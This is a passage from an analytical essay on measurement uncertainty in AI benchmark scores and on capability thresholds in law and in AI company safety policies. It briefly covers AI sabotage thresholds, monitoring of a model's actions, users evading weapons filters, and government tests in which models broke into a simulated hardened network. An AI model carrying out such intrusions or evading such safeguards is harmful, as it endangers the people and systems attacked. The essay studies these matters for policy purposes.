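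4. Solving for *n* gives *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

For a true rate near 80 per cent, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16, which gives:

| Half-width of the 95% interval | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points | About 1,540 |
| 1 point | About 6,150 |
| 0.1 points | About 615,000 |

Making the confidence interval a tenth as wide takes a hundred times as many questions. Most evaluators can't write 615,000 good questions, so a test score reported to a tenth of a point usually looks more exact than it is.

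### Related questions and repeated runs

These figures assume that the questions are independent, but many tests ask several questions about the same passage or piece of code. A system that misunderstands the passage is then likely to get several of them wrong. If each group has *m* questions and the results within a group have a correlation of *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

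Suppose that the 500 questions come in 100 groups of five, each based on one passage, and that results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. This divides the effective number of questions by 3, so the test is only as informative as one with 167 independent questions. The standard error rises from 1.7 to 3.0 points, and the system with a true rate of 82 per cent now fails about a quarter of the time. Adding new passages would reduce the error more than adding a sixth question to every group, which would hardly help.

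Survey researchers have long used this correction. Evan Miller, then at Anthropic, recommended it for tests of language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). He found that accounting for groups of related questions can more than triple the standard error on popular tests.

Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose that a model always gets 350 of the 500 questions right, always gets 50 wrong, and has a 60 per cent chance on each of the other 100. Its expected score is 82 per cent. Repeating the test *k* times and averaging gives a standard error of

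√((*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*),

where *B* is the variance between questions and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same question. Here *B* is about 0.100 and *W* is 0.048. Ten runs reduce the standard error from 1.7 points to 1.4, and even a million runs would leave it at 1.4, because they would all use the same 500 questions.

This holds if the evaluator wants to know how well the model answers questions of this kind in general. If the evaluator wants only its expected score on these 500 questions, their selection adds no uncertainty, and the standard error is 1.0 points after one run and 0.3 after ten. If a report gives only "82 per cent, plus or minus 0.6", the reader can't tell which of these quantities the evaluator measured.

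Comparing two systems takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones. Suppose one system has a true rate of correct answers of 82 per cent and the other 80. If each answers its own 500 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.5 points. If they answer the same 500 and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.8 points, because a hard question lowers both scores.

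### Errors that every question shares

More questions do not correct an error that affects the whole test, just as repeated readings do not reveal the missing millimetres of a worn tape. Suppose that an AI grader accepts 93 per cent of correct answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. A system that is right 82 per cent of the time will then score about 77 per cent on average:

0.82 × 0.93 + 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.772.

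This system wrongly fails 93 per cent of the time with 500 questions and almost always with 5,000. An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can correct for this by subtracting 0.05 from the score and dividing the result by 0.88, the difference between the two acceptance rates. To find those rates, someone has to know which answers are correct. That is possible for arithmetic, but some answers may have no correct label for "helpful".

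Borderline answers limit how exact a score can be. Suppose that, of 500 answers, careful graders consider 360 clearly helpful and 80 clearly unhelpful, and would accept either rating for the other 60. The score is 72 per cent if none of the doubtful answers counts as helpful and 84 per cent if all of them do. With 5,000 answers in the same proportions, the evaluator would know both ends of this range more exactly, but the range would be just as wide. If the pass mark is 80 per cent, whether the AI passes depends on the rule someone chooses for counting doubtful answers.

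### One model, two setups

A score can also depend on the software around the model, even when every grade is undisputed. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small computer games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. A program called a harness shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

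The best score was 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. The next table shows how the difference varied with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
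| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The later GPT-6.2 Astra showed the same pattern. It scored 70.3 per cent on the standard harness and 100 per cent on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. With a pass mark of 80 per cent, both models would fail on one harness and pass on the other.

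The uncertainty in "GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" looks definitional, because the phrase doesn't specify the harness or the reasoning effort, just as "the length of this rod" doesn't specify the temperature. A fuller description would remove this uncertainty, but testing the model on more games would not.

A laboratory can correct a rod's length for temperature, but nobody has a similar formula for converting a score from one harness to another. The difference between the two harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points in the table, and on the standard harness the model did worse with low effort than with none. An evaluator who needs the score for a particular setup therefore has to run the test with that setup.

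ARC Prize treats the two scores as answers to separate questions, and they should not be treated as a spread around one value. No run produced their midpoint of about 81 per cent. The standard harness compares models under identical conditions, whereas the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. A researcher who wants to rank models has reason to prefer the first score, and a customer who will use the maker's own software has reason to prefer the second. Stating the setup with each score removes most of the definitional uncertainty, leaving two well-defined quantities with the same name.

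Some uncertainty remains if the question is what the model can do at its best, because nobody can list every possible setup. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the Strands harness, compared with a listed score of 30.16 per cent. Strands has an interest in showing a large difference, and the comparison is fair only if both runs used the same games. But the difference shows why a low score is weak evidence of a model's limits. Apart from sampling error, one successful setup is enough to confirm that a model can reach 80 per cent with some setup, but no number of failed attempts can rule it out.

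### The case for pass marks

A graded score with a description of the setup gives more information than a pass or fail, but people often have to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a model or whether to accept a piece of work. If nobody sets a pass mark beforehand, somebody will choose one afterwards, when they already know which systems it will favour. Setting the mark in advance also lets an evaluator calculate how often the test will give the wrong verdict, as in the table for 500 and 5,000 questions.

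Pass marks are easiest to defend when they correspond to something people care about. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or video animations, well enough for a paying client to accept the result. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's work, and the agent passes if its work is at least as good. The best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index first appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. "Good enough for a client" is vague, and graders may disagree about a particular drawing. But an almost acceptable animation is of little use to a client if fixing it takes as long as making a new one, and an average grade would not show that.

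A round number such as 80 per cent is harder to defend unless someone can say what goes wrong at 79. A known pass mark has the same benefits as an exact speed limit, but 78 or 82 would provide them equally well. People may mistake the number for a natural boundary between safe and unsafe systems, although the evaluator could have chosen another.

### Intervals, grades and "undetermined"

The simplest improvement is to report an interval with the score. On 500 independent questions, a score of 82 per cent has a 95 per cent interval from about 78.6 to 85.4 per cent. A reader can then see that the test does not show whether the true rate is above 80 per cent. The interval covers only sampling error, so the report still has to describe the setup and how graders treated doubtful answers.

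Graded scores preserve differences such as the 17 points between Epoch's two models. They suit developers who want to see whether a system is improving, and customers who can correct imperfect work and use it. They help less when one serious fault outweighs everything else; in that case, an evaluator can report both the average grade and the share of tasks that passed outright.

An evaluator can also add "undetermined" as a verdict, as Epoch does when it reviews other groups' benchmarks. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others. Calling those four flawed would have blamed their makers for faults that nobody had found.

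On a test with 500 independent questions and a pass mark of 80 per cent, an evaluator who wants 95 per cent confidence could pass scores above about 83.5, fail scores below about 76.5, and leave those in between undecided. This rule would almost never fail a system with a true rate of 82 per cent, but it would leave the result undecided 81 per cent of the time. The test would need about 5,000 questions for such a system to pass 95 per cent of the time. With a guard band on one side only, the evaluator could pass any score of about 83 or more with the same confidence, so more systems would pass.

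A result of "undetermined" is most useful if the evaluator also gives the reason. If there were too few questions, someone can write more. If the graders would accept either rating for many answers, the people who rely on the test have to decide how to count those answers. If the score changes with the setup, they have to say which setup matters to them.

Adding questions until the verdict is clear makes a mistaken verdict more likely, just as repeating a laboratory test until a sample passes does. Suppose an evaluator checks the results after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as the score falls outside the 95 per cent band for the questions asked so far. A system whose true rate is exactly 80 per cent should get a definite verdict only 5 per cent of the time, but with five checks it gets one about 14 per cent of the time. Statisticians correct for this by widening the band at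 each check. The evaluator therefore has to set the number of checks before the test begins, and decide then what will happen to a system still undetermined after the last one.

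## Capability thresholds in AI company policies and in law

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers extra duties or safeguards. Legislators and AI companies both use such thresholds to pick out models that could do serious harm. The European Union and California set an exact number for the computation used to train a model, as a stand-in for its ability. The companies mostly describe the ability itself, in phrases such as "significantly help" and "hardened targets". Measurement can show whether most models exceed the number, but the number may be a poor guide to danger. The companies' descriptions are closer to what people worry about, but no test score matches them exactly.

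### Counting operations

Training a language model takes a very large number of additions and multiplications, known as floating-point operations. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> of these operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

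A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is above the EU's threshold and below California's. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the category changes as the best models improve, but the Act's compute threshold stays the same until the European Commission changes it.

"Training computation" also needs a definition, just as "the length of this rod" needed a stated temperature. Suppose that a company spends 0.85 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on its main training run and 0.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> on generating artificial text for the model to learn from. The total exceeds the EU threshold only if both count. Under a recital in the AI Act, both count, as does later fine-tuning. California's act counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but does not mention artificial data.

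Some small models learn from the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the larger model's computation counts when deciding whether the small one is general-purpose, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

### An estimate of 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>

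Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, present two ways to estimate the total. One works from the model. Each of its parameters, or adjustable numbers, takes part in about six operations for every token, or piece of a word, in the training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

With 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

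The other method estimates the total from the speed of the hardware and how long it ran. If 10,000 chips can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, together they could do about 2.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 26 days at full speed. In practice they spend much of that time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of full speed the total is again 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but at 45 per cent it is 1.01 × 10<sup>25</sup>, above the threshold.

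The Commission's guidelines let a provider estimate training compute by any method, provided that the provider judges the estimate accurate to within 30 per cent. For a model with an estimate of 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, that margin gives a range of 0.63 to 1.17 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which includes the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, so the estimate can't settle whether the model is above it. The same is true of any estimate between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10<sup>25</sup>, because a 30 per cent error could put the true value on the other side of the threshold. If the 30 per cent margin is a 95 per cent range on a bell curve, the model with an estimate of 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> has a 23 per cent chance of being above the threshold. If the margin is a hard limit and all values within it are equally likely, the chance is 31 per cent.

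The threshold applies even though the estimates are imprecise. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the threshold or they expect it to, and must explain how they made the estimate, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. On a plain reading, a provider whose best estimate is 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> does not have to notify the Commission, so the rule is a form of simple acceptance. If one method gives 0.95 × 10<sup>25</sup> and the other 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup>, both may be accurate to within 30 per cent. Because providers make the estimates themselves, they have an obvious reason to prefer the method that gives the lower figure.

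Better records of what the chips did would reduce the error but would not make computation a better guide to danger. If improved training methods halve the computation needed for a given ability, a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations can do what used to take 10<sup>25</sup>. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, to support a fixed threshold. That same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the use of a computation threshold as a first filter. A developer can work out the amount of computation before training starts, with almost no effort, and the threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look.

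The AI Act largely follows the second view. A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below it. An error of 30 per cent is tolerable in a measurement used to determine who has to notify a regulator, but it would be much harder to defend in one used to determine who could release a model.

### Putting an ability into words

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that describes dangerous levels of ability. The wording below comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

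| Company | Danger | Models cross the threshold if they can |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks, "Critical" level | "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when told no more than the general aim |
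| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | give people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

A model also reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The lower "High" level covers models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks.

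All of these are vague categories. A trial can measure how much better people do with a model than without it, which researchers call uplift, but it cannot determine how much uplift is significant. Each company therefore has to decide how test results map onto its categories. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, which are scores on early-warning tests that a model should reach before it reaches the dangerous level. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but the company judged that the model had not yet reached the dangerous level. OpenAI combines benchmark scores with expert assessments and publishes no score at which a model becomes "Critical".

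### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, its policy required it to make a positive case that a new model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it had to apply stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

Anthropic tested whether Opus 4 helps people plan how to acquire biological weapons. Some participants wrote a plan using the model and others using only the internet, and experts graded the plans. The company had decided that an uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk and that one of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. According to the model's system card, the internet group averaged 25 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent, an uplift of about 2.5 times.

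That is below the lower figure, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. The margins of error support this judgement, because each average was uncertain by 13 percentage points. The averages could have been 38 and 50 per cent, an uplift of 1.3, or 12 and 76 per cent, an uplift of 6.3. The trial therefore could not show whether Opus 4's uplift was above or below 2.8, or even 5.

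Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 as a "precautionary and provisional" step, and said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included filters that block requests on a narrow range of weapons topics, and more than 100 controls against theft of the model. The company released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without these safeguards, because its uplift was only about 1.7.

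Eight days earlier, Anthropic had revised the standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that the main danger was large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that a few employees capable of theft did not change the risk much. That may well be right, but a company that writes its own standard can meet it by changing the standard as well as by improving the safeguards.

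In February 2026 Anthropic had the same difficulty with a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and had already promised one for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5.

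Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current version keeps the ASL-3 protections, which Opus 4 received provisionally, as the standard minimum for the weapons threshold. It sets no fixed list of controls for more advanced abilities. Anthropic instead recommends that every developer "make a strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, but says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

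This also changed how doubtful cases are treated. In 2025, a model got stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could show that it was well below the threshold. Now the threshold for automated research applies if the company determines that its models have met it. The threshold for sabotage by AI systems is more cautious, because it covers systems that could "plausibly" carry it out.

### A doubling that came to 1.97

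One part of the automated-research threshold looks exact. It requires the pace of AI progress to double, which the policy defines as making two years of normal progress in one. If a measure of progress normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means it grows 81-fold.

Even this threshold took several attempts to define. Readers of the February 2026 version could take it to mean doubling the productivity of researchers, so Anthropic ruled out that reading in April. In July it specified that steady progress does not count if the pace holds only because AI makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Each revision made the definition somewhat clearer, but the company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

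*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR reviewed an unredacted section of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from its figures a speed-up of 1.97 times, just below the threshold of 2. An error of 2 per cent would be enough to put the true value above the threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

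On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for its newest model, dated the day before, said the company did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The two documents are compatible, because the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. This is reasonable, since benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, and a company that waited for them would act late. But it leaves outsiders with less to check. METR could examine the figures behind the 1.97, but Zinner points out that the public has not seen enough of the forecasts to assess the November decision. Anthropic says its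 redactions protect information that could speed up other developers.

### Astra and the "Critical" level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model it was testing. It tightened security, monitored the model's actions for risk and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the "Critical" threshold.

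Astra scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark, so the benchmark could not show the limit of its ability, and the model might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Experts then used the model on well-protected software, where it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. The security company Irregular also tested the model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, says that it solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 per cent), compared with 34 (15 per cent) for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone still had to judge that the results amounted to "many" systems, or to a "novel" strategy, because none of these figures is the threshold.

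On 1 December, the British government's AI Security Institute published another test, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which used a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, the later model, broke into the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

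The institute judged that its results supported the "Critical" rating. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that they bear in particular on whether a model can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. But the test differed from a real attack in several ways.

| Test condition | Bearing on the rating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards were off | Little, because the rating concerns what a model can do without them |
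| No security team was watching | Unclear, because "hardened" may or may not include human defenders |
| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | Counts against "end-to-end", because they began as if an attacker already had a foothold |
| The network was smaller than most, with no cloud systems or real users | Could go either way, with fewer ways in but less to navigate |

Sampling error is a minor problem here. If each run has the same independent chance of success, 12 successes in 12 put that chance above about 78 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. More successful runs would raise this figure, but they would not show whether a network without defenders counts as a hardened target.

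The results are strong evidence that the models can take over a well-protected network once they have a foothold, and weaker evidence that they can manage the whole attack. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately. A cautious reader could call the "end-to-end" condition unresolved on this test alone, but OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" three months earlier on other evidence.

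The institute calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling" because a test can confirm that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. It notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. As models approach a threshold, evaluators are therefore likely to conclude often that "we cannot rule it out".

### Safety margins

Near a capability threshold, a developer or regulator can miss a dangerous model or place unnecessary requirements on a harmless one. These errors correspond to the consumer's risk and the producer's risk in laboratory testing. A safety margin below the threshold, like a guard band, makes the first error rarer but the second more common.

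If the EU applied its duties to every model whose estimated training computation was above 0.77 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the duties would cover every model over 10<sup>25</sup>, provided the estimate was off by no more than 30 per cent. But providers whose models took only 0.8 or 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would pay for testing and paperwork that the law did not mean to require. The new threshold would also treat estimates of 0.76 and 0.78 differently. Mistakes there would matter less, because a model wrongly placed just below the new threshold would still not exceed the original one.

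Nobody knows how wide the margin should be for AI abilities. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would give warning well before larger-scale training took a model to the threshold. The company later found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish such a buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. In October 2024 it replaced the figure with a requirement for informal estimates, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. A laboratory can calculate a guard band from its standard uncertainty, but there is no comparable figure for "significantly help".

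### Treating doubt as a crossing

When tests did not settle whether a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic (with Opus 4) and OpenAI (with Astra) both acted as if it had. This approach makes developers less likely to miss a dangerous model, and it requires no estimate of the margin. It also gives them a reason to test well, since they can avoid the extra safeguards only by clearly showing that the model is below the threshold. If unresolved models were instead treated as below the threshold, a developer that tested less thoroughly would find fewer crossings.

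The safeguards burden both the company and its users. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned that its checks might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Someone who needs the model to repair a flaw could lose time because other people might misuse it.

Anthropic's main argument against a binding rule of this kind is that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, but any developer can make it at any time, and a commitment matters most when keeping it is inconvenient. Anthropic does still pause voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic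 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it wants, which is the reason for wanting a rule.

The new line separates models for which a developer can rule out the capability in question from models for which it cannot. This line also has borderline cases, as one would expect from higher-order vagueness, and it was the subject of Anthropic's complaint about subjective assessments. As models become more capable, a developer can rule out the capability for fewer of them. Once it can't do so for any new model, every new model gets the stronger safeguards and the threshold no longer separates them.

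### Duties that rise gradually

A third remedy is to make less depend on any one threshold. Suppose a law required 100 hours of outside testing for every 10<sup>24</sup> operations of training. A model with an estimate of 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> would need 900 hours, and if that estimate were off by 30 per cent, the correct figure would be between 630 and 1,170. Under a single threshold, the same error could determine whether the model gets any outside testing at all. Some models would still get too much or too little testing, but large mistakes would be rarer.

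When Anthropic revised its policy in 2025, it wrote that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In its current policy, it suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger lighter versions of the same safeguards. OpenAI varies its restrictions by user. It gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and it applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk.

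A graduated scale is more complex, with more rules for developers to follow and regulators to check. It also gives small companies some duties that a high threshold would have spared them. Some decisions, such as whether to publish a model's weights, are all-or-nothing and cannot be graduated. A scale with steps still draws a line at each step, though with less at stake, and a smooth scale still requires someone to choose where it starts and how steeply it rises.

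### Judgement in place of a number

Expert judgement can identify a small model with dangerous abilities and exempt a large one without them, so it can reduce both errors that come from using training compute as a poor proxy for those abilities. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, or accept a provider's argument that a model above that threshold does not. Anthropic dropped its fixed tests in 2024 in favour of judgement, explaining that tests set in advance may miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that the best tests change often.

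Developers then find it harder to predict the verdict, and two careful experts may disagree about the same model. The experts may also have an interest in the answer. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside reviewers must examine a risk report if it covers models past the automated-research threshold and its redactions keep readers from judging the conclusions. These reviewers must not have a financial stake in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements, but the policy gives them no veto.

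When judgement replaces a fixed threshold, the standard of proof becomes the new line. A developer needs a "strong argument" to proceed, and "strong" is as vague as "significantly help". Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and proposes that third parties eventually decide which arguments are adequate. A single outside body could apply the standard more consistently than competing companies do, and would have less reason than a developer to find that developer's arguments convincing, but it would still have to decide close cases one at a time.
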